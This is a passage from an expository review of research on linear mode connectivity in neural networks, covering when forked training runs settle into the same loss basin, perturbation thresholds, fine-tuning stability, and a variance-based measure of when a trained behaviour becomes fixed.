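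Stability and accuracy are linked only over a range of sparsities. For ResNet-20, they appeared together when between 51% and 13% of the weights remained. With more than 80% remaining, even randomly pruned networks reached full accuracy. With less than 13% remaining, no choice of $k$ gave full accuracy, though error still fell when the subnetworks became stable. The barrier separated the known cases well, but the experiments don't show that instability causes the loss of accuracy.

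### The early change in the network's kernel

Why should the barrier vanish after a few epochs? The most developed answer concerns the neural tangent kernel, which describes how learning from one example affects the network's output on another. If $J_t(x)$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs for input $x$ with respect to all its weights at time $t$, the kernel is

$$\kappa_t(x,x') = J_t(x)\,J_t(x')^\top$$

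A large value means a small training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$ a lot. If these derivatives never changed, training would amount to fitting a linear model with fixed features. In real networks they change because the network learns new features.

Fort and colleagues tracked the speed of this change by comparing the kernel at each point with the kernel 0.4 epochs later. The kernel changed very fast at first, then settled to a slow, steady rate. Its speed and the barrier between children fell over the same few epochs.

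They also tested how useful the early features were. They trained a ResNet-20 normally up to some epoch, froze the derivatives, and trained the resulting linear model. A model frozen at epoch 3 or 4 ended with at most a third of the error of one frozen at the start. To match 200 epochs of ordinary training, they had to delay the freeze until somewhere between epochs 30 and 90. So features that cut the error this much appear at about the time the basin becomes fixed, and the network keeps improving them long afterwards.

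Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, turned this association into an argument. Suppose that after the fork at step $k$ the gradient of the output with respect to the weights stays constant. Then for any later weights $w$,

$$f_w(x) = f_{w_k}(x) + \nabla f_{w_k}(x)^\top (w - w_k)$$

The output is now linear in the weights, so blending the weights of two children gives the same result as blending their outputs:

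$$f_{\alpha w^1 + (1-\alpha) w^2}(x) = \alpha f_{w^1}(x) + (1-\alpha) f_{w^2}(x)$$

The right-hand side is an ensemble, the weighted average of two networks' predictions. Ensembles usually do at least as well as their members, so the barrier would be zero.

The argument holds only if the gradients are constant, and a constant kernel is not enough. For example, the two-weight network $abx$ has derivatives $bx$ and $ax$, so its kernel is $(a^2+b^2)xx'$, which equals $2xx'$ at both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. However, the gradients at these two solutions have opposite signs, and the barrier between the solutions is 1.

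To test the idea, Jeffares and colleagues repeated the ResNet-20 experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each layer's gradients changed over the epoch after the fork. The barrier disappeared at about the time the gradients stabilized, most clearly those of the output layer. But some gradients in other layers kept changing, and they concluded that stable gradients cannot fully explain the connectivity.

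Freezing experiments by Fort and colleagues support the same conclusion. Children of a fork at epoch 3 are connected, yet a model with its gradients frozen at epoch 3 still does worse than an ordinary network. The children's gradients must therefore change enough to improve performance without creating a barrier between the children. So constant gradients would be sufficient for connectivity, but real networks connect well before their gradients become constant.

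Many quantities also settle in the first few epochs, so two of them may fall together without one causing the other. An intervention is more informative about cause. When Jeffares and colleagues started from a ResNet-20 already trained on SVHN, a collection of street-number photographs, the barrier on CIFAR-10 was much lower. The gradients of the network's hidden and output layers also settled earlier, as the explanation predicts, but those of its batch normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, changed more than they did without the SVHN training, which the explanation does not predict.

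### Easy examples connect before hard ones

The barrier is an average over a dataset, so it doesn't show that the barrier falls earlier in training for some examples than for others. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, scored every training picture by how wrong a network was about it early in training. If $p$ lists the probabilities the network assigns to the classes and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the score is the average length of $p - y$ over ten training runs. They then forked networks and measured the training-error barrier separately on the 1,000 pictures with the lowest scores, the 1,000 with the highest, and a random selection.

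The barrier fell close to zero for very early forks on the easy pictures but stayed high for much later forks on the hard ones. The pictures with the highest scores tend to be unusual for their class, with odd backgrounds or camera angles, and some have wrong labels.

A 2-point criterion can miss a barrier that affects only a few pictures. For example, a 20-point barrier on 5% of the pictures adds only one point to the overall figure, so the fork counts as stable. The time when a network "becomes stable" is therefore better read as the time when its handling of typical pictures stops depending on training noise.

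The persistent barrier on hard pictures could also come partly from the network's lower confidence on them, rather than from a different arrangement of the landscape. A network is usually confident about easy pictures, so a blend can lose much of that confidence and still give the right label. On a hard picture, a small drop in confidence may be enough to change the label. Measuring the loss on each group would help separate the two explanations, because the loss rises as confidence falls, even before the label changes.

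Paul and colleagues also found that the part of the kernel belonging to hard pictures changes faster throughout training. That fits the kernel explanation, since child runs stay disconnected longest on the examples that are still reshaping the network's features. Paul and colleagues later corrected the published paper because a software bug had spoiled its results on scores computed before any training, but the corrected version keeps the forking results.

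### Learning rate, warm-up and architecture

In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues changed one ingredient of training at a time to see which ones produce a barrier. They forked runs only at step 0, so their results show what makes untrained networks unstable but not how long the instability lasts. Most of their networks were small. The simplest nonlinear one, with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, was connected from the start when trained on MNIST with SGD.

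The optimizer made the largest difference. With Adam at a high learning rate, the same one-layer network had a test barrier of 2.9 points. The gap between Adam and SGD was much larger in deeper networks, even linear ones, which have no ReLU units. At the lower of the two learning rates tried for each optimizer, an eight-layer linear network had a barrier of 0.06 points with SGD and 74 points with Adam.

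Lower learning rates and warm-up both reduced the barrier. In the one-layer network with Adam, raising the rate gradually over the first 10 of 200 epochs reduced the barrier from 2.9 points to 0.2. Since changing only those epochs removed most of the barrier, the copies in this network must diverge mainly during them, when large steps carry them in different directions. The pruning results are consistent with this, because the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks that were stable from step 0 were those trained with a low learning rate or warm-up.

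Changing the batch size had no significant effect, although Shapira expected smaller batches, which make each step noisier, to drive copies further apart. Three other changes also made little difference: turning off momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), adding weight decay (which shrinks the weights a little at every step), and changing the shape of the learning-rate schedule. Altıntaş and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, and the networks were small, so batch size could still matter in other settings.

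Architecture affected connectivity through weight sharing, which made it worse. A convolutional layer processes small patches of the picture and applies the same weights to each. When the researchers kept the patches but gave each one its own weights, the network stayed connected. Harder datasets also raised the barrier, even relative to the accuracy the networks reached on them.

That last result matches the order in which Frankle and colleagues' networks became stable, with MNIST first, CIFAR-10 next and ImageNet last. But their networks also differed in size, architecture, optimizer and schedule, so this order alone cannot show that a harder task delays stability.

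### Late forks of language models

Developers of language models now routinely fork training runs to get a better model. They make several copies of a nearly finished model, continue training each one a little differently, and average the weights. The averaged model, often called a soup, is only useful if the copies are still compatible.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, describes a fork at almost 99% of training. The model with 7 billion weights first trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its developers then made three copies and trained them on the same 50 billion tokens of selected text, in a different order for each copy, while lowering the learning rate to zero. These 50 billion tokens were about 1.2% of each copy's total training. They averaged the three copies to produce the final model. For the versions with 13 and 32 billion weights, the developers averaged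 four copies, one of which had trained on a larger sample.

They tested the method on six mixtures of text, comparing the average of three copies with the best single copy on four groups of questions. The average won 21 of these 24 comparisons and tied two. In the one it lost, on a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, the average scored 43.0% and the best single copy 60.5%, a difference of 35 problems. Copies that were compatible on the other three groups of questions were evidently not compatible on this one. The report nevertheless describes the average as consistently equal or better.

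An average tests only one blend, so these results do not measure the barrier. But the average of three copies lies in the middle of the triangle between them, a point that comparisons of two children do not test. With the one exception, the average was at least as good as the individual copies.

In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) forked language models from a shared pretrained checkpoint into branches that could differ in data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimizer. They averaged several checkpoints within each branch to smooth out short-term fluctuations. They then measured the loss along the line between two branches by blending their averages in varying proportions. The best blend had a lower loss on held-out text than either branch.

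In a bowl-shaped region of the loss, averaging the parameters of two copies can give a lower loss than either copy has. For example, if the loss is $\theta^2$ and the copies finish at $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = -1$, each has a loss of 1, but averaging their parameters gives a loss of 0. Huang and colleagues develop this into a theory in which all copies lie in one such region. Averaging $N$ independent branches then divides the loss due to their scatter by $N$, but leaves any error that they all share. Because the theory assumes that the copies share a basin, it can't be evidence that they do.

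They also included a branch only if its training loss stayed within 1% of the baseline's, because some recipe changes destabilize a run. This selection favours connectivity, so the result shows that copies trained with different optimizers or learning rates can remain compatible, but not that they always do.

A smaller model gives a similar result. *Limite 1B* (2026) continued training one base model in three runs with different data orders and learning rates, using about 6 billion tokens. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the averaged model scored higher than all three runs and the base model.

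In all three cases the fork came after pretraining, by which point ResNet-20 would have been stable for most of its run. The results therefore show only that these language models' basins were fixed by the end of pretraining, which could have happened 1% or 90% of the way through. Finding out when would require forking pretraining itself at a series of early steps and measuring the loss barrier between the finished networks from each fork, which none of the three reports does. Each additional early fork would take nearly as much compute as a second pretraining run.

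## How small a change can still redirect training

The children of an ordinary fork can end up in different basins either because the network was so sensitive when it was copied that almost any difference would have separated the copies, or because it was fairly robust but the noise after the fork was strong enough to separate them anyway. The design of Frankle and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because the children receive different batches at every step until the end, and the size of the resulting noise depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the gradients at the time. Training every child for the full number of steps equalizes the schedule, but the gradients still differ between checkpoints.

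A given training recipe also produces noise of only one size. Once the children of a fork are connected, the barrier stays near zero for all later forks, whether the network can barely withstand that noise or could withstand a hundred times as much. For instance, *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on the curvature along such connections, found the same early onset in a ResNet-110, but how much more noise the network could withstand remains unknown.

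### One disturbance, then identical training

Kwok and colleagues separated the two factors with the single-disturbance design mentioned earlier. They train a network to step $t$, copy it, and change the weights of one copy once:

$$\theta'_t = \theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights, $\varepsilon$ for the direction of the change and $\sigma$ for its size. Both copies then train to the end on the same batches in the same order, with the same crops and flips and deterministic hardware arithmetic. The researchers confirmed that two copies with no perturbation finish identical.

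They scale $\varepsilon$ to the typical length of the initial weight vector, so $\sigma = 0.01$ means a change 1% as large as the initial weights. They don't perturb biases or normalization weights, although perturbing only those parameters gave similar trends. At the end, they measure the barrier in training loss using 11 blends of the two copies. Because they vary $t$ and $\sigma$ independently, they get a barrier for each combination of time and size, rather than one for each time as in an ordinary fork.

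A single perturbation should separate copies less than continuing noise does, so a barrier in this design implies that ordinary training would also be unstable at that point. To check this, the researchers scaled the perturbation to the size of the noise in one training step, and the resulting barriers were a lower bound on those from ordinary forks. The absence of a barrier doesn't imply that ordinary training would be stable, because copies with no barrier between them after one perturbation might have one after thousands.

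### The threshold in ResNet-20

The main experiments used a ResNet-20 with about a million weights, wider than the version in earlier sections. It trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps and reached 89% test accuracy. The learning rate rose over the first 500 steps and then fell steadily.

At initialization, a perturbation of 0.01% produced a large barrier. The researchers then applied it to smaller and smaller fractions of the weights, and changing a single weight was still enough. That weight moved by about a ten-thousandth of its typical initial size, which is well below hardware noise.

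The same small perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied after 0.5% of training (step 125). At that point, the network has been trained once on about a third of the training images, and the learning rate is still rising. After half of training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initialization scale produced a barrier.

Summers and Dinneen had already found extreme sensitivity at initialization. They changed one randomly chosen first-layer weight of their 14-layer classifier by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else the same. After three epochs, the two networks' accuracies differed by more than 10 points, though the gap shrank to about a tenth of a point by the end of training. Across a hundred such runs, pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with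 10.7% when every source of randomness varied. The same change to a linear model, which has no hidden layer, altered no predictions. Kwok and colleagues also measured the barrier between the copies and, more importantly, tested perturbations at later times.

Part of the later rise in robustness may come from the schedule. Copies perturbed halfway through have only half the steps left to separate, at a learning rate that is already falling. This can't explain the drop in sensitivity 0.5% of the way through training, when almost the whole run remains. Growth in the weights can't explain the overall trend either, even though $\sigma$ is relative to their initial size. The weights would have to grow about a thousandfold for a 10% perturbation late in training to be as small relative to them as a 0.01% perturbation at the start.

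Changing the training recipe moved the threshold but did not remove the initial sensitivity. Training was more stable with a warm-up ten times as long or with a wider network with fewer layers, and less stable with Adam. Even the wide network with the long warm-up developed a barrier when perturbed at initialization. The paper is inconsistent about batch size and weight decay: the main text links larger batches to more stability and weight decay to less, while the appendix reports the opposite for both, so neither effect is established. Kwok and colleagues also call instability near initialization universal, but this goes beyond the networks they tested, and LeNet on MNIST was already stable to ordinary training noise at step 0.

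*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that larger random perturbations raise the final barrier, and suggests a possible mechanism. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts called singular components, and the strongest ones matter most for performance. Linearly connected networks tend to share their strongest components. When the researchers perturbed networks long before these components had converged, the components stopped matching and linear connectivity disappeared at the same time. The paper speculates that blending two networks preserves the components they share and cancels the others, which does little harm if only the weak components differ. If so, a small early perturbation would redirect training by changing which strong components develop.

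### The direction of the disturbance

Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation is the gradient on a freshly drawn batch, rescaled to the chosen size, so it points in a direction that ordinary training might take. A Gaussian perturbation adds independent random noise to the weights, scaled across layers in the same proportions as at initialization, so its direction is unrelated to the task.

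At initialization, Gaussian and batch perturbations both produced high barriers. Later in training, the networks tolerated larger Gaussian perturbations than batch perturbations. The researchers conclude that early instability depends mainly on the state of the network, whereas later instability also depends on the direction of the perturbation.

The number of dimensions probably explains much of this. In a space of a million weights, a random perturbation moves the weights only about a thousandth of its length along any particular direction. If only a few directions lead out of the basin, a Gaussian perturbation mostly moves the weights in other directions. Gradients from the training data concentrate on directions that matter for the task, so they may move the weights further along those few.

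The two-weight network $abx$ is the simplest example of how a nudge's direction matters, because the sign of $a+b$ determines which solution the network reaches. In the run described earlier, subtracting slightly more than 0.005 from each weight at the start flips the outcome. The amount subtracted from each weight must exceed 0.10 at $t = 1.5$ and 1 at the solution $(1,1)$, two hundred times the initial threshold. But adding an amount to $a$ and subtracting the same amount from $b$ never flips the sign of $a+b$, however early or large the nudge is, because the sum stays the same.

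This limits what we can learn from ordinary forks about other interventions. A basin that is stable to a new data order may still be unstable to a change of task, new training data or a direct edit to the weights, because each of these pushes the network in different directions. Kwok and colleagues warn that findings from training noise may not transfer to other kinds of perturbation.

### Whether the copies only reordered their neurons

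Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to the trained ResNet-20s to test whether the barriers came only from neurons ending up in a different order. It did not lower the barriers. They consider this informative because weight matching usually lowers them at least a little between networks with different initial weights, even when other methods work better.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Separately initialized networks have their neurons in arbitrary order, so a sensible matching can greatly improve the alignment. Copies of one network start with corresponding neurons in the same positions, and that order may already be the closest match by weight. An algorithm that matches neurons only by how close their weights are would then leave most of them where they are, even if some more distant arrangement would remove the barrier.

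In the ResNets, weight matching moved more neurons when the barrier was higher, but the correlation was weak. This gives only slight support to a conjecture from an earlier workshop paper by Kwok and colleagues, that a network's sensitivity is related to how easily it becomes permuted relative to another. For the vision transformers and BERT models they also studied, weight matching returned the original order, so it couldn't test the idea there.

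Alignment can also fail to remove a barrier because the blended network's activations vary too little. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) cites work by Jordan and colleagues, who found this problem and repaired the blend by rescaling the activations. Kwok and colleagues used layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, so this problem was probably smaller in their networks.

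Angular CKA, a measure of distance between networks, gives better evidence because it does not require finding a permutation of neurons. It compares how two networks represent the same inputs. For every pair of inputs, it computes how similar one network's internal outputs are, then compares the resulting pattern with the other network's. Reordering the neurons leaves the pattern unchanged. Earlier and larger perturbations produced greater distances, and pairs of networks with higher barriers were also farther apart. Averaging the predictions of the original and perturbed ResNets improved accuracy more when the distance was greater, which couldn't happen if the two networks computed the same function.

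So the copies are not the same network with its neurons in a different order. Some permutation might still connect them, because separately trained networks also compute different functions, yet Sharma and colleagues removed most of the barrier between two of them with a single permutation. The failed alignment makes it plausible that reordering doesn't cause the barrier, but doesn't prove it.

### Whether the copies separate exponentially

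The term "butterfly effect" comes from the theory of chaos, in which small differences typically grow exponentially. A simple approximation predicts the same for training. If $\delta_t$ is the difference between the copies' weights, one step of gradient descent changes it to

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H_t$, the Hessian, is the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. Along a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta h$. If $h = -2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 1.2, and the difference grows about 38-fold in 20 steps. Strong positive curvature can also drive copies apart, because each step then overshoots by more than the last.

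This approximation predicts that the difference can grow exponentially and that its final size should be proportional to $\sigma$. But in ResNet-20, Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and that the curves for different perturbation sizes were nearly indistinguishable. They leave the actual mechanism open.

Their result does not rule out a short exponential phase at the start. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, found one in a small digit classifier trained by gradient descent on the whole dataset at each step. At a learning rate of 10, far above the usual range, perturbations of size $10^{-8}$ grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The average growth rate was 0.68 per step, so the perturbations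 nearly doubled at each step. They found no exponential growth at conventionally small learning rates. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) reports a growth rate of about 0.33 at a learning rate of 1.

If the difference between copies grows fast and then levels off, that would also explain why the ResNet-20 curves hardly depended on $\sigma$, since the difference would reach the same plateau from any small starting value. This also fits Summers and Dinneen's experiment, in which changing one weight in about the tenth decimal place made the accuracies differ by 0.18 points within one epoch, or roughly a hundred steps. But the experiments that directly showed exponential growth used unusually high learning rates and no random batches, so the explanation remains untested for ordinary training.

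### Fine-tuning and longer pretraining

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on a new task. Ordinary training noise often produces no barrier between fine-tuned copies, so adjustable perturbations are especially useful. Kwok and colleagues perturbed several kinds of pretrained network during fine-tuning and averaged each result over two runs.

ResNet-50s were pretrained on CIFAR-100 for 75,000 steps and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and the experiment was repeated with the datasets swapped. Networks fine-tuned from a checkpoint at 0.24% of pretraining were about as unstable as networks trained from scratch. When fine-tuning started from checkpoints at 30% and 100%, perturbations of up to 1% produced training-loss barriers of at most 0.01. Networks were more stable when transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 than in the other direction.

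These stable copies were still far apart. With the fully pretrained CIFAR-100 network, a perturbation of 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning left the finished copies 39.4 units apart in weight space, and a perturbation a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. The barrier was zero in both cases, so the copies ended up in different places within the same basin. Greater distance went with a higher barrier in ResNet-20, but there was little or no such relation in the BERT models, so distance is not a reliable substitute for measuring the barrier.

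In language models, more pretraining did not always increase stability. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The final checkpoint had the highest barriers on two of the five language tasks, QNLI and RTE. OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, also became less stable on school mathematics problems after longer pretraining.

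A comparison of two vision transformers (ViTs) supports the same conclusion. The published models had the same architecture and 86 million weights, but one had received additional training on ImageNet. When fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, that model had barriers about ten times as high as the other's. This is only one pair of models, and the schedule of the additional training is unknown. If the result holds up, the difference between images and text does not fully explain the difference between the ResNets and the language models.

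Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may make a model overfit its pretraining data and become brittle. As support, they note that the last MultiBERT checkpoint did worse on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning, but all three checkpoints scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Despite its lower stability, the last checkpoint was the most accurate on both tasks after fine-tuning, with 91% on QNLI against 84% for the earliest. Repeated passes through the same data can't be the whole explanation, since MultiBERT was trained for about 100 passes and the more stable ResNet-50s for about 200.

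In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that networks become more brittle as they train. They pretrained small language models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run, and then added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also damaged the longer-trained models more.

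This experiment measures immediate damage and doesn't include further training to show where a perturbed copy ends up. The copy could lose accuracy and then recover in the same basin. Still, if a given displacement raises the loss more after long pretraining, the low-loss region around the network has become steeper, and a perturbation or a series of fine-tuning steps may be more likely to carry a copy out of it. This could plausibly explain the higher barriers in MultiBERT and OLMo, though neither study tests the link directly.

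### A threshold in place of a date

Given these results, stability is better described by a threshold on perturbation size than by a single training step. For a given kind of perturbation, let $\sigma^*(t)$ be the smallest size that still produces a barrier above some tolerance when applied at step $t$. Perturbations smaller than $\sigma^*(t)$ leave the network in the same basin. In ResNet-20, this threshold starts at or below a tiny change to one weight and rises to roughly 10% of the initialization scale by the middle of training.

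The date when a network's solution becomes fixed depends on the size of the perturbation, since it is the point in training when the smallest change that can still redirect the network exceeds that size. Changes of 0.01% lose most of their effect by 0.5% of the way through training. Ordinary training noise stops producing a barrier after about 3% of training in Frankle and colleagues' version of ResNet-20, while a perturbation of 10% can still redirect the network after half the run. The date also depends on the perturbation's direction, since the network tolerates larger Gaussian perturbations than batch perturbations late in training.

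The threshold also depends on the training process. During fine-tuning, later perturbations generally produced lower barriers, as in training from scratch. But the threshold at the start of fine-tuning can be lower after longer pretraining, as in MultiBERT and OLMo. So a model that was firmly settled in its basin under the pretraining recipe may be easier to redirect once the task changes.

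## How to measure when a behaviour becomes fixed

An experimenter can use forks to find when any measurable property of a finished network became fixed, not only its loss basin. Let $B$ be such a property, for example the share of pencil sketches that a photograph classifier labels correctly, or whether a language model refuses a certain request (1 if it refuses, 0 if it complies). A spread of, say, 3 percentage points among the children means little unless we know how much $B$ varies between runs in general.

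### The settled share

Write $S_t$ for the complete state of training at step $t$. A textbook identity, the law of total variance, splits the variation in $B$ at that step:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(B \mid S_t)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[B \mid S_t]\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(B \mid S_t)]$ is the variance among the children of one parent, averaged over parents, and $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[B \mid S_t])$ is the variance between the parents' own averages, each taken over all the children that parent could have. Dividing by the total gives the fraction of the final variation that is already decided at step $t$, which we can call the settled share:

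$$s(t) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(B \mid S_t)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

The settled share is 1 when all children of a parent end up alike and 0 when, on average, it makes no difference which parent a child came from. It is derived from the identity and is not an established metric for neural networks. In research on computer simulations, Zhang and Chen (2026) describe the same ratio as a Sobol' index in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*. A Sobol' index is the part of a simulation's output variance that comes from a chosen set of inputs. For a training run, the chosen inputs are everything that happened up to step $t$. Zhang and Chen also use the fact that the ratio equals the correlation between two children of the same parent, which makes it easier to picture.

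Every fork must copy the optimizer's averages and the position in the data as well as the weights. If a child run restarted from the beginning of the corpus, it would repeat documents its parent had already trained on, so its outcome would not be a sample of the outcomes the parent could have reached.

### A worked example

Take a yes-or-no behaviour, coded as 1 and 0. If it appears with probability $p$, its variance is $p(1-p)$. Suppose that at some step half the parents are in states from which 90% of children will show the behaviour, and the other half are in states from which 10% will. Over all children the behaviour appears half the time, so the total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Within either kind of parent the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and

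$$s = 1 - \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 0.64$$

In this example, two children of the same parent agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for two children of randomly chosen parents. The scale is stricter than it may look, because a share of 0.95 would require the two kinds of parent to produce the behaviour in about 98.7% and 1.3% of their children.

Nobody can train all the children a parent could have. With ten children, each parent's average contains some luck, and the luck makes the parents look more different than they are. If $V$ is the true variance between parents and $\hat V$ the variance of the averages the experimenter sees, Zhang and Chen prove that with $N$ children per parent

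$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] - V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(B) - V}{N}$$

In the example $V$ is 0.16, so ten children inflate it by 0.009 and the naive share comes out at $0.169/0.25$, or about 0.68. With two children it would be 0.82. Even if the parents' states decided nothing at all, ten children would give a share of 0.10. Solving for the true share gives the correction

$$s = \frac{N\hat s - 1}{N - 1}$$

which turns 0.676 back into 0.64. This removes the error on average but not in any single experiment, and when the true share is near zero, the corrected estimate can be negative.

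### Why the share cannot fall

Let $M_t = \mathbb{E}[B \mid S_t]$ be the average outcome over all continuations from the state at step $t$. For a later step $u$, averaging $M_u$ over all the ways training could go between $t$ and $u$ gives $M_t$ again. Applying the law of total variance to $M_u$ then shows that

$$\mathrm{Var}(M_u) = \mathrm{Var}(M_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(M_u \mid S_t)\big] \ge \mathrm{Var}(M_t)$$

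The variance between parents cannot shrink and the total variance stays the same, so the settled share never decreases, although an estimated curve may dip by chance. A large dip suggests that the forks left out part of the training state. Information about the outcome could be stored only in the optimizer's averages for a while, and a share computed from the weights alone would then drop and recover.

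A single run can become less decided, however. Suppose 90% of a parent's children will show the behaviour. At a later step, 80% of its continuations might be certain to show it, while the other 20% might each have a 50% chance. The average probability is still 90%, and the average variance has fallen from 0.09 to 0.05, but the variance for those 20% has risen from 0.09 to 0.25.

The proof also assumes one training recipe from start to finish. The MultiBERT checkpoints that were easier to redirect after longer pretraining don't contradict the proof, because changing the length of pretraining before fine-tuning changes the recipe.

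### Commitment and convergence

If the data and the architecture force every run to the same outcome, forks look stable from step 0. That is convergence. Commitment means that different parents would end differently and each parent's children follow their own parent. The difference only shows when the experimenter compares parents, as these invented cases illustrate:

| Children showing the behaviour, by parent | Total variance | Variance within parents | Settled share |
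|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for half the parents, 0% for half | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% for half, 10% for half | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 50% for every parent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% for every parent | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 100% for every parent | 0 | 0 | undefined |

If 90% of each parent's forked runs reach the same outcome, most siblings agree even though nothing up to the fork has affected the outcome. If all of them do, the outcome doesn't vary and the formula gives 0/0.

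*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) appears to show a real case of convergence. In a simplified model that can be solved exactly, an agent's starting tendency to choose one of its options determines which of two lasting outcomes it reaches. To test whether this holds for trained networks, the researchers set that tendency to 10%, 50% or 90% at the start, using 20 seeds for each. All 60 narrow networks ended in one class of outcome and all 60 wide networks in the other. Forks of the narrow networks would presumably have agreed from the first step, but only because the outcome depended on width rather than on the path training took.

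If sixty runs show no exceptions, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 5%, and with only ten runs it could be much higher. If a quarter of all runs ended differently, ten parent runs would show no exceptions about 6% of the time.

What counts as convergence also depends on which runs are compared. If the narrow and wide networks are pooled, the outcome varies and is fully settled at step 0. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give figures for a less extreme case in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took billion-weight language models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different collections of text, with three runs for each, and gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. This amounts to a fork at the end of pretraining with two children per parent. They then measured how often each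 model failed to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safety training. The text collection accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. Across all 25 collections, the settled share at the end of pretraining is therefore 0.81. For runs on the same text, it is $32/(32+19)$, or about 0.63. Both figures are rough, because the 95% interval for the pretraining run's part is 16% to 59%.

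### What can distort the result

Children of a late fork have little time to diverge, which is why the barrier experiments included a full-length control. For behaviours, the ordinary fork is the right choice for finding out whether inspecting a run halfway would reveal how it will end, since it doesn't matter then if the outcome is fixed only because little time remains. The full-length version tests whether the network itself has become hard to redirect. If the settled share jumps just where the learning rate drops, the drop may have fixed the behaviour, which might have stayed unsettled for much longer in the same network at a constant rate.

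A coarse measure can make child runs look alike when they aren't. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, studied small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 97. At 500 steps after the fork, test accuracy was below 1% for 61% of the checkpoints and above 99% for 14%, so most differences in accuracy would have been zero. Truong used the logarithm of the test loss instead.

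Truong's design is the closest existing one to a behavioural fork with a variance split. Truong continued each of 114 checkpoints three times with the optimizer state restored. Each repeat had two branches trained on identical batches, one of them with weight decay tripled for 200 steps, and the outcome was the difference in log loss between the branches. Relative to the differences between checkpoints, this outcome was highly reproducible, scoring 0.934 out of 1 after 500 steps. The score was lower after 1,000 and 2,000 steps, as noise accumulated. It covers the response to one intervention over a short period, using checkpoints from different stages of training, so it doesn't measure how much of the final behaviour was already settled.

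Two of Truong's precautions would apply to any forking experiment that measures behaviour. Before measuring anything, Truong ran the same branch twice from one seed and required every bit of the weights, optimizer state and outputs to match, since two runs that have drifted apart can still have the same rounded accuracy. Truong also gave each parent checkpoint its own set of random seeds. If the parents shared seeds, so that the first child of each trained on the same batches, the second child likewise, and so on, chance effects would shift all the parents' averages in the same direction, and the correction for having ten children per parent would subtract too much.

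Some tests measure almost nothing about a model at the relevant scale. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten language models with 7 billion weights each that differed only in their initial weights. The models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%. When the lettered options were removed and the models were scored on whether they favoured the text of the right answer, they averaged 37.5%, and the standard deviation between them fell from 0.49 points to 0.12. A settled share based on the lettered version would therefore show when a model's guesses became fixed.

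If the model samples its answers, the measured variance includes noise from the test as well as differences between training runs. This noise counts as variance within parents, so it lowers the share of variance between parents, and even a fork at the last step would appear less than fully settled. Testing each finished model twice makes it possible to correct for this. The correlation between the two sets of results is the highest share the test can show, and dividing the measured share by it removes the effect if the noise is about equally large for all models. Chang and colleagues applied a similar correction to their comparisons, which used 20 sampled responses per prompt.

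Averages can also hide clusters. Suppose a parent's ten children label 60% of sketches correctly on average. All ten may be near 60%, or five may be near 30% and five near 90%, in which case the parent could still have developed either of two solutions. The settled share is also an average, taken over parents. The 0.64 in the worked example would also result if 64% of parents were completely settled, half of them on yes and half on no, and the remaining 36% were equally likely to go either way. Plotting every child separately reveals such clusters.

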